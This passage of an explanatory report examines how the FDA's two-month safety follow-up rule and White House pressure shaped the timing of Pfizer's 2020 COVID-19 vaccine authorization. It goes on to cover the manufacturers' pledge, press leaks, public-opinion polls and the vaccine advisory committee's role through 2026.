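If the trial had reached a median of two months of follow-up on November 3 and the FDA had authorized the vaccine that day, half of the participants would have needed their second dose by September 4, 60 days earlier. They would have needed their first dose 21 days before that, by August 14, only 18 days after the trial opened.

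That calculation leaves out the time the FDA needed to review the data. Pfizer applied on November 20, and the FDA authorized its vaccine 21 days later, on December 11. With a review of that length, Pfizer would have had to apply by October 13. The table shows when half of the participants would have needed their first dose under the two-month rule and under two shorter ones.

| Median follow-up required | First doses needed by, with no review time | First doses needed by, with a 21-day review |
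|---|---|---|
| 60 days | August 14 (18 days after opening) | July 24 (3 days before opening) |
| 49 days | August 25 (29 days after opening) | August 4 (8 days after opening) |
| 30 days | September 13 (48 days after opening) | August 23 (27 days after opening) |

Under the two-month rule and a normal review, a vaccine could have been authorized by Election Day, November 3, only if volunteers had been vaccinated before the trial began. Even a one-month rule would probably have delayed authorization past that date. Pfizer applied on November 20, and counting back two months, half of the participants had received their second dose by about September 21. A month of follow-up would have lasted until October 21, and a 21-day review until November 11.

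Pfizer's decision in September to enlarge its trial from 30,000 participants to 44,000 also moved the median later, because the added volunteers joined last. The FDA had separately asked for manufacturing details at least a month before an application, so Pfizer would have had to send them by mid-September.

### Why the efficacy result came in November

Besides safety data, Pfizer needed evidence that the vaccine worked, which meant waiting until enough participants caught COVID-19. A case counted only if it arose at least seven days after the second dose, so no case could count before August 24.

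An independent committee was to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases, with a final analysis at 164. Early looks are less reliable because a few cases either way can change the result, so the trial plan required higher efficacy at those points. At 32 cases the vaccine had to show an efficacy of 76.9%, according to Science. With groups of equal size, that meant at most 6 cases among the vaccinated against 26 on placebo, since efficacy is one minus the ratio of vaccinated cases to placebo cases (1 − 6/26 = 76.9%).

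Some outside experts thought 32 cases were too few, and other manufacturers planned a first look at about 50. Pfizer's head of vaccine research, Kathrin Jansen, told Science that the FDA had "strongly recommended" a change. By mid-October, infections among participants had risen from one or two a day to ten or more, so the companies expected to reach 62 cases soon after 32 and agreed to drop the first look at 32 cases.

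While the companies negotiated the change, they stored participants' nasal swabs instead of testing them. Positive tests would have confirmed cases, and at 32 cases the old plan would have required the companies to report the results to the FDA. They might also have had to tell investors. On October 27 Bourla said that the trial had not reached 32 cases. The FDA approved the new plan on November 3, Election Day. Once the companies had tested the stored samples, they had 94 cases, which the committee reviewed on November 8. Pfizer announced an efficacy above 90% the next day. With vaccine and placebo groups of equal size, that means no more than 8 of the 94 cases were among vaccinated people.

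Trump accused Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats of holding the news back until he had lost the election. The journal *Science* found no evidence that politics had influenced the decision, and both Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech, denied it. Ugur Sahin, the head of BioNTech, said the FDA had never hinted at any concern about the election and that the change "was our decision".

However, the change probably delayed the announcement. Science reported that the 62nd case occurred on November 3, and the committee had 94 cases on November 8, an increase of about six a day. At that rate, the 32nd case would have come around October 29. A vaccine with 90% efficacy would very likely have passed the test at 32 cases, so the original plan could have produced a positive result within days of the election, perhaps just before it.

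The guidance may have contributed to that delay. In it, the FDA advised companies to time their interim analyses, ideally, for when they would also have the required safety data. Bourla acknowledged on October 16 that Pfizer could not apply before the third week of November because of the safety data requirement, so an October result would no longer have let the company apply sooner. Neither company gave this as its reason, but it made an early analysis less valuable to them.

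The White House was therefore wrong to think that the two-month rule was preventing authorization of a vaccine before the election. Without the rule, and with the original trial plan, Pfizer might have applied in the first days of November and received authorization about three weeks later. In September, though, nobody could know how quickly participants would fall ill, and Bourla was still forecasting a result in October. Meadows had reason to think that the rule would determine whether authorization came before the election, so his attempt to remove it still tested the FDA's resolve.

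### Did waiting cost lives?

Pfizer did wait because of the rule. When it announced the result on November 9, Bourla said that the company could not apply on efficacy alone and expected to have the two months of safety data in the third week of November, according to The Hospitalist. Pfizer applied on November 20, so the rule delayed the application by at most 11 days. If the dropped analysis is included, FDA advice could have delayed it by about three weeks in total.

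Critics of the wait can make a serious case from those figures. On the day of the announcement, infections were setting records and hospitals were close to capacity. The first doses were likely to go to medical workers and people with high-risk health conditions, so even a short delay could have been deadly. Volunteers in Pfizer's smaller early trials had been vaccinated earlier than those in the main trial, and a dangerous reaction common enough to outweigh a 90% reduction in illness should have shown up within weeks. Sahin said that "every day counts" and had wanted the earliest possible look at the data.

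The number of lives at stake in an 11-day delay depends on how many doses were ready, who would have received them and how likely those people were to die in the meantime. Pfizer expected to produce up to 50 million doses worldwide by the end of 2020, enough for 25 million people. Earlier authorization would have sent out the first doses sooner but would not have increased that supply. Protection took about 28 days from the first injection, so the lives at stake were mostly those of people who would have caught the virus about a month later.

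The FDA had to choose the rule before anyone knew the trial results. As far as anyone knew in September, the best vaccine might be only 50% effective, with protection that faded after six weeks, and the agency would be recommending it to millions of healthy people. The rule also protected the vaccine's reputation. Polls showed that many Americans expected Trump to force through an unproven vaccine, and that distrust could lead people to refuse it. Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the two months of follow-up could "destroy the scientific credibility" of an authorization. That is plausible, but nobody has tested whether a six-week rule would have reduced the number of people who got vaccinated.

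The advisory committee was more worried that the wait was too short. On October 22, members broadly agreed that the FDA should not accept less than the guidance required, according to slides the FDA later presented. RAPS reported that the committee's consumer representative, Sheldon Toubman, asked whether two months was "a little short", given the World Health Organization's three.

A more flexible rule might have served both aims. The FDA could have said in advance that it would accept five or six weeks of follow-up if a vaccine proved 90% effective, and offered it first to the people at greatest risk. Marks's willingness to accept seven weeks suggests that the agency did not regard 60 days as a medical threshold. But a sliding scale would have been harder to defend politically that autumn, because the White House could have bargained over each step.

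### Britain's authorization and the December 11 calls

Of the 32 days between Pfizer's announcement and the vaccine's authorization, 11 went to collecting safety data and 21 to the FDA's review, which had nothing to do with the rule. The agency faced a new round of pressure during the review.

On December 1 a Fox News reporter told Hahn that White House officials were describing "a vigorous discussion" with him about how to speed up the authorization. Hahn forwarded the message to Meadows, who replied that it was "Totally made up". The next day Britain temporarily authorized Pfizer's vaccine, the first COVID-19 vaccine authorized by a Western country. Hahn passed on the news, and Meadows told him and Marks to come to his office that day.

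Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, nine days before the United States, because its regulator finished its review sooner. The FDA's review included the public committee meeting it had promised in October, which it held on December 10. The two-month rule does not explain the gap, because Pfizer had already collected the data and applied to the FDA by December 2.

The committee backed the vaccine, and that evening Meadows texted Hahn to ask for a call. Hahn told him that the FDA had decided to authorize the vaccine. Early the next morning, before the agency had announced anything, Trump tweeted that Hahn should "Get the dam vaccines out NOW". Meadows then sent Hahn three text messages, each telling him to call.

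Hahn told the subcommittee that Meadows was "very demonstrative" in insisting that the FDA issue the authorization as quickly as possible, and that he made a "truncated statement" that Hahn thought might refer to his own job. Hahn said that when he asked Meadows to clarify, Meadows hung up. The press reported at the time that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine by the end of the day. Hahn's testimony is consistent with those reports, but he did not claim to have heard an explicit ultimatum. The two men spoke again later that day about the leak of their first call.

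The FDA issued the authorization on December 11. The calls may have brought it forward by hours or a day but had no visible effect on the standard. The trial had met the requirements for efficacy and two months of follow-up, and Hahn had told Meadows of the decision the night before. The pressure was heavier than in September, when nobody is reported to have threatened Hahn's job, but by December the president and the FDA wanted the same outcome and disagreed only about timing.

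Hahn later told the subcommittee that the government should strongly consider making the FDA independent of the health department, whose leaders can reverse the agency's scientific decisions.

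## The drug companies' pledge and press coverage in 2020

Vaccine manufacturers had promised not to apply for authorization too early, and during the FDA's dispute with the White House, reporters kept publishing what officials told them about the blocked guidance. The promise and the coverage both made the FDA's standard harder to lower, but they depended on the agency more than they appeared to at the time.

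### What the companies promised

On September 8, 2020, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi published a joint pledge. They called it "historic" in their press release, which SynBioBeta published as *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020).

Most of the pledge is too general to check. The companies promised to put the safety of vaccinated people first, keep to high scientific and ethical standards, and work toward a sufficient supply of vaccines. The only commitment that limited what they could do was to wait until they had demonstrated safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial before applying for approval or an emergency use authorization. The trial had to be "designed and conducted to meet requirements of expert regulatory authorities such as FDA", according to Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker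 Pledge*.

Under the pledge, a company could not apply for emergency authorization just because a few hundred early volunteers had produced plenty of antibodies. The emergency law does not require a phase 3 trial, and the FDA had authorized hydroxychloroquine and plasma before any randomized trial had shown a benefit.

But the companies did not say how long they would follow participants after the last dose, how effective the vaccine had to be, or how many cases of illness they would count before applying. They named no outside judge of whether a company had demonstrated safety and set no penalty for applying too soon. The words "such as FDA" also allowed them to rely on a regulator in another country.

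The pledge's larger weakness was that it depended on the FDA's own requirements. The companies wrote that the FDA had "clear criteria" for authorization. Yet Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues (2020) reported in *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* that companies were privately asking the agency what authorization would require. The FDA had told manufacturers only informally that it expected at least two months of follow-up, so someone who read the pledge in September could not have learned this from it.

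Pfizer originally planned to analyze the results at 32 cases. The 32nd case probably came around October 29, when the median follow-up was about 38 days. If Pfizer had kept that plan, and the FDA had given in to Meadows and dropped the two-month follow-up requirement, Pfizer could have applied within days if the vaccine passed the test. It would still have kept its pledge, because its phase 3 trial would have met the FDA's requirements.

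The companies had also promised to act in line with "existing standards and practices", and a critic could have answered that this might mean the standards of September 8. But no public document contained the two-month rule on that date, so the critic would have had little to cite.

The companies partly made up for this vagueness by releasing their trial protocols, the plans that define a case and set when analysts may examine the results. Moderna and Pfizer published theirs on September 17, and AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson followed within a week. Companies do not usually publish these plans while a trial is running. Their release let outsiders see and criticize Pfizer's plan to first analyze the results after 32 cases. Pfizer later dropped that analysis but attributed the decision to the FDA's advice.

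### Why rivals signed together

The companies signed the pledge amid growing concern that the Trump administration would rush a vaccine to market, according to MedCity News' *Biopharma CEOs seek to reassure public on Covid-19 vaccine development*. A week earlier, seven drug industry chief executives had published an open letter urging that "political considerations should be put aside", as Dyer reported in the *BMJ*. In its annual review for 2020, Pfizer described the pledge as a commitment to "scientific principles, not politics". The company was praising itself, but it also had a commercial reason to keep its distance from the White House, because people might refuse a vaccine they saw as a campaign product.

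Each manufacturer also had reason to care what its rivals did, because one company's dangerous vaccine might have led people to refuse all of them. A company that waited alone risked losing its lead to a competitor that applied early. The joint promise reduced that risk, although the companies could enforce it only through public embarrassment.

The pledge placed little immediate constraint on most of the companies. Only three companies had begun phase 3 trials in the United States when the nine signed, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. By early October, only Pfizer could have applied before the election, according to Fierce Pharma (2020). Moderna's chief executive had told the *Financial Times* that his company would wait until late November at the earliest, and a group of outside experts urged Pfizer to wait as well.

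Pfizer publicly took the FDA's side on October 6. Albert Bourla wrote on Twitter that the agency's independence was "today more important than ever" because politics had eroded trust in vaccine development, according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*. His statement made it harder for the White House to argue that it was protecting manufacturers from an unwelcome rule, and it may have made it easier for Meadows to give up. It cannot explain the FDA scientists' decision to post the rule in the agency's committee papers that day, because they had been planning to do so for more than a week.

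Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, gave industry scientists some of the credit for the outcome. He told Kaplan and colleagues that very few people in industry would want "to appear as if they were pushing for a product on the president's timeline". By that account, the companies were worried about how they would look, which they would not have been without press coverage of the dispute.

### How leaks protected the guidance

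A leak makes it riskier to change a document in private, because readers can compare the final version with the one officials first proposed. On September 22, The Washington Post reported that the FDA was about to issue a tough standard for vaccines. Trump attacked the plan at a press conference the next day. But if he or Meadows then weakened the guidance, reporters would probably notice and find officials willing to explain what had happened.

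Hahn relied on the prospect of press coverage when he resisted changes to the guidance, which he told the House panel "would be obviously reported and would further reduce vaccine confidence". Stars and Stripes, carrying a Washington Post report, also quoted him as saying in the same answer that he "totally supported the science" behind the guidance. The prospect of coverage also gave the White House a reason to leave the text alone. Trump wanted to announce a vaccine before the election, and a scandal over the rules would leave fewer people willing to take it.

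Hahn gave this account in January 2022, after months of criticism that he had been too compliant, so he had reason to emphasize his resistance. No document shows that Meadows was afraid of the coverage, and he did not give way until the FDA itself had published the requirement. Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's second-in-command under President Obama, said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Covid Report Stirs Calls for FDA to Rebuild Public Trust* (2022) that "it was transparency that got the White House to back off". The timing supports this claim if transparency includes the FDA's own publication, but news stories alone had not been enough.

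News coverage probably did more than the drug companies' pledge to protect the FDA's wording. Officials had asked Hahn to consider changes, but The Washington Post reported that the White House approved the same standards the FDA had proposed. If nobody outside the government had known about the two-month follow-up requirement, Meadows's aides could have bargained for one month without having to defend it in public.

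Press coverage could also make a minor document important. FDA scientists had chosen the committee papers as the quieter route, but press attention helped the agency once the papers were published. On October 6, Hahn's chief of staff, Keagan Lenihan, warned the health department that reporters would probably link the papers to the blocked guidance. Any attempt to withdraw the appendix would then have drawn coverage too.

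Some officials criticized political interference under their own names. On September 10, eight senior FDA directors warned in *USA Today* that real or perceived interference could destroy the agency's credibility. Hahn endorsed their statement on Twitter and announced that new vaccine guidelines were coming, which made it more awkward for the White House to withhold them later. But most of the detailed reporting relied on anonymous officials, so readers could not judge their motives.

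Bad publicity may also have protected Hahn's job. Some officials thought Trump would not risk the coverage that would follow firing his FDA commissioner weeks before the election. Others were less sure, and Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer, told Kaplan and colleagues that "nobody is particularly safe, even now". Someone leaked Meadows's December 11 call to Hahn within hours. The leak came too late to affect the decision on Pfizer's vaccine, but it would have made it hard for the White House to give another reason for firing Hahn.

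### Coverage that did not stop a decision

The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine on March 28, 2020, despite critical press coverage. Two days earlier, the journal *Science* had reported that Trump's support for the drug dismayed many scientists.

Other parts of the media had been pushing for the drug. On March 16 the Fox News host Laura Ingraham interviewed a lawyer who claimed that it would prevent infection and "get rid of" the virus completely. Two days later she emailed Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser. The same day Alex Azar, the health secretary, told Hahn and Robert Kadlec to look into the drug and its manufacturing after "Laura Ingraham mentioned on her show" that Sanofi made it, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. On March 23 Mehmet Oz, a physician with a daytime television show, wrote to Kushner that a potential solution to the pandemic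 was "at our fingertips". Kushner asked him how to speed it up, according to Stars and Stripes.

In August, Hahn apologized for overstating the benefit of plasma a day after scientists and reporters challenged his figure, but the authorization stayed in place.

Reporters had less to compare the decision with in March than in September, because the FDA had not published or drafted a specific standard for COVID-19 treatments. The public was also frightened in March and wanted a treatment, and the president could present himself as getting them one. By September, many people were more worried that he would give them a vaccine too soon.

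### What the polls showed

KFF (2020), a nonprofit that studies health policy, found that 62% of American adults worried that pressure from the Trump administration would lead the FDA to approve a vaccine before making sure it was safe and effective. The concern was much more common among Democrats (85%) than Republicans (35%). KFF interviewed 1,199 adults between August 28 and September 3, just before the companies' pledge. When asked whether they would want a free vaccine that the FDA had approved before the election, 54% said no and 42% said yes, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (2020).

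Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports a larger survey of 10,093 adults, conducted from September 8, the day of the pledge, to September 13. The share who would definitely or probably get vaccinated had fallen from 72% in May to 51%. Most respondents (78%) worried more that approval would be too fast, while 20% worried more that it would be too slow. Here the parties were closer, with 86% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans more worried about haste, even though the White House was pressing for speed.

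COVID Collaborative's *Americans' Views on a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), also from September, found that 79% of adults were concerned about a politically rushed approval. In the survey, 44% of all adults and 54% of African Americans said that approval before Election Day would make them less confident in the vaccine.

Willingness to be vaccinated did not recover quickly after the pledge. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift*, a study that followed adults in five states, found it at its lowest in the survey wave of September and October. Willingness later rose, and Pew's next survey found that 60% of adults intended to get vaccinated, according to Courthouse News. Pew surveyed 12,648 adults between November 18 and 29, according to YubaNet (2020), after the election and after Pfizer had announced an efficacy above 90%, so the increase is weak evidence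 about the effect of the pledge or the guidance. The September figures are also hard to interpret, because one vaccine trial had paused that month over a participant's possible side effects.

### Experiments on timing and endorsement

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures*, Bokemper and colleagues (2021) asked about 5,000 American adults in September 2020 to imagine that the FDA had approved a vaccine on a particular date. People thought the vaccine was less safe and less effective when that date was a week before the election rather than a week after. Their intention to get vaccinated was also 14% lower (University of Washington, 2021). In a second experiment, an endorsement from Anthony Fauci raised confidence and intended uptake among supporters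 of both parties.

Only the date had changed, not the vaccine, so even a sound approval just before the election would probably have reduced trust somewhat. Emergency authorization may also have reduced trust. In *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, a survey study from earlier in the pandemic, participants were more hesitant about a vaccine with an emergency authorization.

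In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) reported a larger experiment, run from October 1 to 17, 2020, as the dispute over the guidance was ending. They asked 14,946 adults how likely they would be to take a free, safe and effective vaccine that the government had approved on a fast track. About two-thirds of those who saw no endorsement said they were likely to take it. Others read that one of several people or institutions had endorsed the vaccine.

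Fauci's endorsement raised the share of people willing to take the vaccine by 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10 points). Trump's endorsement lowered it by 9.2 points, mostly because Democrats became less willing, while strong Republicans became more willing. When people read that both men had endorsed the vaccine, the average effect was close to zero.

Independence from politics was not enough to make an endorsement work. In this experiment and a second one in spring 2021, endorsements from people and institutions other than Trump often had no effect or reduced willingness to get vaccinated. Fauci's endorsement no longer helped in the second experiment, but that experiment included only people who were still unvaccinated, who may have been harder to persuade. Neither experiment tested the companies' pledge, and both measured what people said they would do, which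 may differ from what they did. The results support Hahn's fear that visible political involvement would reduce trust, but they do not show how much trust a two-month rule would restore.

Exposing interference may reduce trust in the agency that sets a standard, even if press coverage helps protect the standard. Katharine Head, who studies health communication at Indiana University-Purdue University, Indianapolis, told Bloomberg Law that the House report "further degrades trust in these public health institutions". People who read that the White House had tried to weaken the vaccine rules might remember the attempt but not that it failed.

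### Could either have worked without the FDA?

The pledge could not have preserved the two-month standard without the FDA, because the companies had promised only to meet whatever the FDA required. Pfizer could have chosen to wait longer, but when Bourla explained in October why the company would not apply before the third week of November, he cited the safety data the FDA required. Moderna's commitment to wait until late November also followed the FDA's planned rule.

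The press depended less on the agency's leaders, since a junior official can leak a document that a commissioner wants to keep private. But career scientists first had to have written a strict document to leak. Reporters also could not reject an application. If Azar had overruled the FDA, or Trump had replaced Hahn with someone who would accept a month of follow-up, newspapers would have reported it, and Pfizer could still have applied without breaking its pledge. The company would then have had to decide whether to sell a vaccine on terms that most adults in KFF's poll said they would refuse.

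## The FDA's vaccine advisory committee, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, before the FDA authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, outside experts on its Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) publicly questioned Pfizer's scientists about the trial and asked the agency's reviewers about their concerns. The FDA had promised this public review in October. Reporters could publish a leaked document, but they could not question the scientists or reviewers. The committee, however, meets only when the FDA calls it, and it votes on questions that the FDA writes.

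### How a meeting works

The FDA commissioner or a designated official chooses the members and the chair, according to FDA's *Charter of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee*. Members come from fields such as virology, pediatrics and biostatistics and serve terms of up to four years. The charter calls for at least 15 voting members. Industry representatives may attend but not vote. The rules on removal are open to argument because members serve "at the discretion of the Commissioner", yet the charter also lists good causes for ending a term early, such as frequent absence or a demonstrated bias.

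The commissioner may also add temporary voting members for a single meeting to supply missing expertise, make up a quorum or simply "when considered appropriate". They can outnumber the standing members. According to the attendance list in FDA's *Summary Minutes 162nd Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021), 14 of the 22 people who voted on Pfizer's vaccine were temporary members, and six of the 13 standing members were absent. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began their study of such members, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, by noting that little was known about their role in the agency's decisions.

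The FDA checks members for financial conflicts of interest before each meeting. Federal law generally bars government advisers from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the agency can grant waivers. It issued one for the Pfizer meeting and posted it online. Two of the seven temporary members at the October 22 meeting needed waivers, according to Pink Sheet's *Cast Members In US FDA's COVID-19 Vaccine Advisory Committee*.

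Before each meeting, the FDA and the manufacturer post papers. For Moderna's vaccine, the FDA (2020) posted its own review and the company posted its 83-page *Sponsor Briefing Document* (2020), so anyone could compare the two. At the Pfizer meeting, 21 people shared the hour set aside for public comment. The designated federal officer, an FDA employee, calls the meeting, approves the agenda and may end the session. The members then vote yes or no, or abstain, and the result is only advisory.

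### The three meetings of 2020

On October 22, 2020, the committee spent nine hours on the FDA's general requirements for COVID-19 vaccines, before any company had applied. Members asked whether two months of follow-up was enough and criticized what the trials were measuring. Most trials counted COVID-19 of any severity, so a vaccine might pass mainly by preventing mild illness. Philip Krause, deputy head of the vaccine office, replied that a trial based on severe cases might have to be almost ten times as big. He added that no known vaccine worked against mild disease without working better against severe disease (Mezher, 2020, *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions as first readouts loom*).

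Other members wanted the FDA to inspect factories before authorizing a vaccine, or worried that protection measured so soon after the second dose might fade. Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative, opposed any emergency authorization because he thought the public would take the term as a sign of haste. Krause's superior, Marion Gruber, nevertheless concluded that the FDA's approach was "right on the money". She said it might be difficult to change what the ongoing trials were measuring.

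The criticism changed little in the trials, but it helped the FDA politically. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020) said the experts' doubts that two months of follow-up was long enough might validate the agency in its battle with the White House.

The December 10 meeting considered only Pfizer's vaccine. The FDA added five members to the panel, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Adds New Faces To Vaccines Adcomm For Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 Review*. The agency asked whether, on the totality of the evidence, the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and older. Seventeen members voted yes, four voted no and one abstained.

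Some members had objected that the trial included too few 16- and 17-year-olds. Others pointed to the small number of severe cases, or asked about two people in Britain with a history of severe allergies who had reacted badly to the vaccine. The FDA answered that the vaccine's fact sheet would warn people with a severe allergy to any ingredient not to take it. Several members asked the agency to raise the minimum age in the voting question, perhaps to 18. The FDA kept the original wording and gave members no chance to explain their votes, according to The Hospitalist. The four who voted no may have opposed the vaccine only for teenagers, but the tally does not include their reasons.

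A week later the committee voted 20 to 0, with one abstention, that the benefits of Moderna's vaccine outweighed its risks for adults (Oakes, 2020, *VRBPAC*). Michael Kurilla, an official at the National Institutes of Health, abstained. He thought people had misread the vote on Pfizer's vaccine as support for full approval, so he asked the FDA to put the words "emergency use" into the question. The agency and the rest of the committee declined, according to BioPharma Dive. Kurilla also said that, with few doses available, a blanket statement covering everyone over 18 was "just too broad", The Hospitalist reported.

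Outside scrutiny made the trial data, the FDA's analysis and the experts' reservations public before the agency decided, which had not happened with hydroxychloroquine or plasma. But the committee never had to oppose the president over a weak vaccine. The efficacy results were so strong that most members would probably have voted yes under any administration, and nobody knows what the FDA would have done if they had voted no.

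### How often the FDA follows its advisers

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) compares votes at 376 meetings of FDA advisory committees from 2008 through 2015 with what the agency did next. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

The FDA overruled far more favorable votes than unfavorable ones, largely because committees voted yes about two and a half times as often as no. The rates were much closer. The agency was stricter than its advisers after 23% of favorable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavorable ones, according to MedCity News (2019). It was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was divided. The researchers found no link between these disagreements and press coverage, speakers at the public hearing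 or members' conflicts of interest.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the committees that advise on human drugs, from 2010 through 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes. Where they differed, the agency was usually more lenient than the committee, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. Much of the difference between the two findings comes from how long the researchers waited before counting the FDA's actions, as their figures for new drugs show.

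| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

*The later counts leave out eight votes that a second committee vote replaced.*

After a year, the FDA had followed its advisers' negative votes about as often as their positive ones. Over a longer period it approved a third of the drugs they had voted against, typically after nearly two years. Some companies may have returned with better evidence, so a late approval does not always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency usually did not ask the committee to review the new data, and it held second votes on only eight drugs. The committee had rejected six of them the first time and supported all six the second time, so a second vote would not necessarily have prevented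 approval.

A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the committees influence the agency. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency or simply predict what it was going to do. The agency may also assemble a panel likely to favor the decision it wants.

The FDA has also been consulting its advisory committees less often. Meetings of the drug committees fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Vaccines had never gone to a committee automatically. The FDA approved 44 vaccines between 2000 and 2019 and convened VRBPAC for 21 of them, according to WKNO's *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*.

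If the FDA refers only the applications it expects its advisers to support, it can agree with them nearly every time and still avoid their judgment on the difficult ones. A recent review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets Daval's results in roughly this way. It suggests that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. This motive is plausible, but Daval and colleagues did not test it, and they also mention the time and cost of preparing meetings and the disruption of the pandemic as possible explanations. Researchers quoted by RAPS questioned whether the FDA has stable, transparent criteria for choosing which drugs to refer, since it gave only broad explanations for not referring some of them.

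### Aduhelm

The FDA's best-known departure from a committee's advice concerned Aduhelm (aducanumab), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the outside experts voted almost unanimously that the evidence did not show it worked, but the FDA approved it the following June.

The FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval, a route for drugs that improve a measure thought likely to predict a benefit to patients. The drug cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA accepted this as a reason to expect slower mental decline. The agency overruled the committee's vote on whether the trials showed that the drug slowed the decline itself, and it did not ask the committee to vote on approval based on amyloid.

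Three members of the committee resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, co-wrote the Daval study. He therefore had a personal stake in how the FDA treats its advisers, although the study's counts come from public records that others can check. The resignations drew attention to the decision but did not reverse it. Daval and colleagues use the episode to illustrate how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling advisers without adequate justification.

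The FDA has overruled closer votes with less controversy. In 2019 its cancer advisers voted 8 to 5 to wait for a trial's results before approving Xpovio, a drug for multiple myeloma, and the agency approved it anyway. The agency has also overruled its vaccine committee, which voted 16 to 2 in 2021 against approving a Pfizer booster for everyone aged 16 and older, according to the FDA's minutes. A few months later the agency authorized boosters for the general population without reconvening the committee.

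### Decisions without the committee in 2025

Under the second Trump administration, the FDA made several vaccine decisions without convening VRBPAC. In February 2025 it canceled the committee's meeting on the next season's flu strains (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Flu vaccine advisory committee meeting cancellation raises concerns about HHS' future*). The agency then chose the strains for vaccine makers without the committee.

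In May the FDA approved the delayed Novavax vaccine with a narrower label than it had originally planned. That month it announced that it would require placebo-controlled trials for some COVID-19 vaccines. It changed this standard without first consulting the committee, which had debated the same kind of question for nine hours in October 2020. The committee met on May 22 to advise on the strain for the next COVID-19 vaccines, and again in October.

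Most of the missing meetings would have covered new products. VRBPAC reviewed an application for a new vaccine in May 2023 and did not review another until June 2026. The gap began under President Biden, so the Trump administration cannot have caused all of it. Anna Durbin, a committee member from Johns Hopkins, told NPR that meetings had become less frequent since January 2025.

### Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine

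In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine. Like the company's COVID-19 vaccine, it uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. In a trial of more than 40,000 adults aged 50 and older, the vaccine had been 26.6% more effective than a standard flu shot.

The agency sent a refusal-to-file letter, which normally tells a company that its application is too incomplete to examine. The FDA rarely sends these letters, issuing 98 in response to about 2,400 applications between 2008 and 2017, according to BioSpace's *All the Ways Moderna's Flu Vaccine Rejection Letter Shocked Us*. Vinay Prasad, then head of the biologics center, signed this one himself, although the head of the office responsible for the product usually does so. *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine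 after initially refusing to review it* (Dent, 2026) reported that he overruled career scientists in signing it.

Prasad objected that Moderna had compared its vaccine with a standard-dose shot, which was not the "best-available standard of care". BioSpace's *FDA Refuses To Review Moderna's mRNA Flu Vaccine, Claims Trial Inadequacies* reports that Moderna published the letter and replied that the center had told it in writing, before the trial, that a standard-dose shot was acceptable. If so, the agency was demanding more evidence after the company had collected what the agency asked for. In 2020 the White House had wanted a lower standard for a vaccine it was eager to announce, whereas here an FDA appointee raised the standard for a vaccine whose technology Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had publicly disparaged. The published accounts attribute the refusal to Prasad, not to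 an order from Kennedy.

The objection had some merit. People over 65 can get high-dose flu shots, so a comparison with the standard dose does not show which vaccine would protect them best. Separate Moderna data showed that its vaccine produced stronger antibody responses than a high-dose shot, but antibodies are only an indirect sign of protection. These issues were well suited to discussion by a committee. Jesse Goodman, who once ran the biologics center, asked why the FDA would not review the application in full, identify any gaps and discuss them in public, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FDA won't review Moderna application for first mRNA-based flu vaccine*.

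The FDA agreed to review the vaccine about two weeks after refusing, following widespread criticism. The committee had no part in the reversal because it had no application to consider. By the time it met on June 18, Prasad had left the agency and Makary had resigned as commissioner. Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* that FDA reviewers had posted papers pointing out shortcomings in the data. At the meeting, the reviewers said they had found no major safety problems. After six and a half hours, all nine voting members supported the vaccine.

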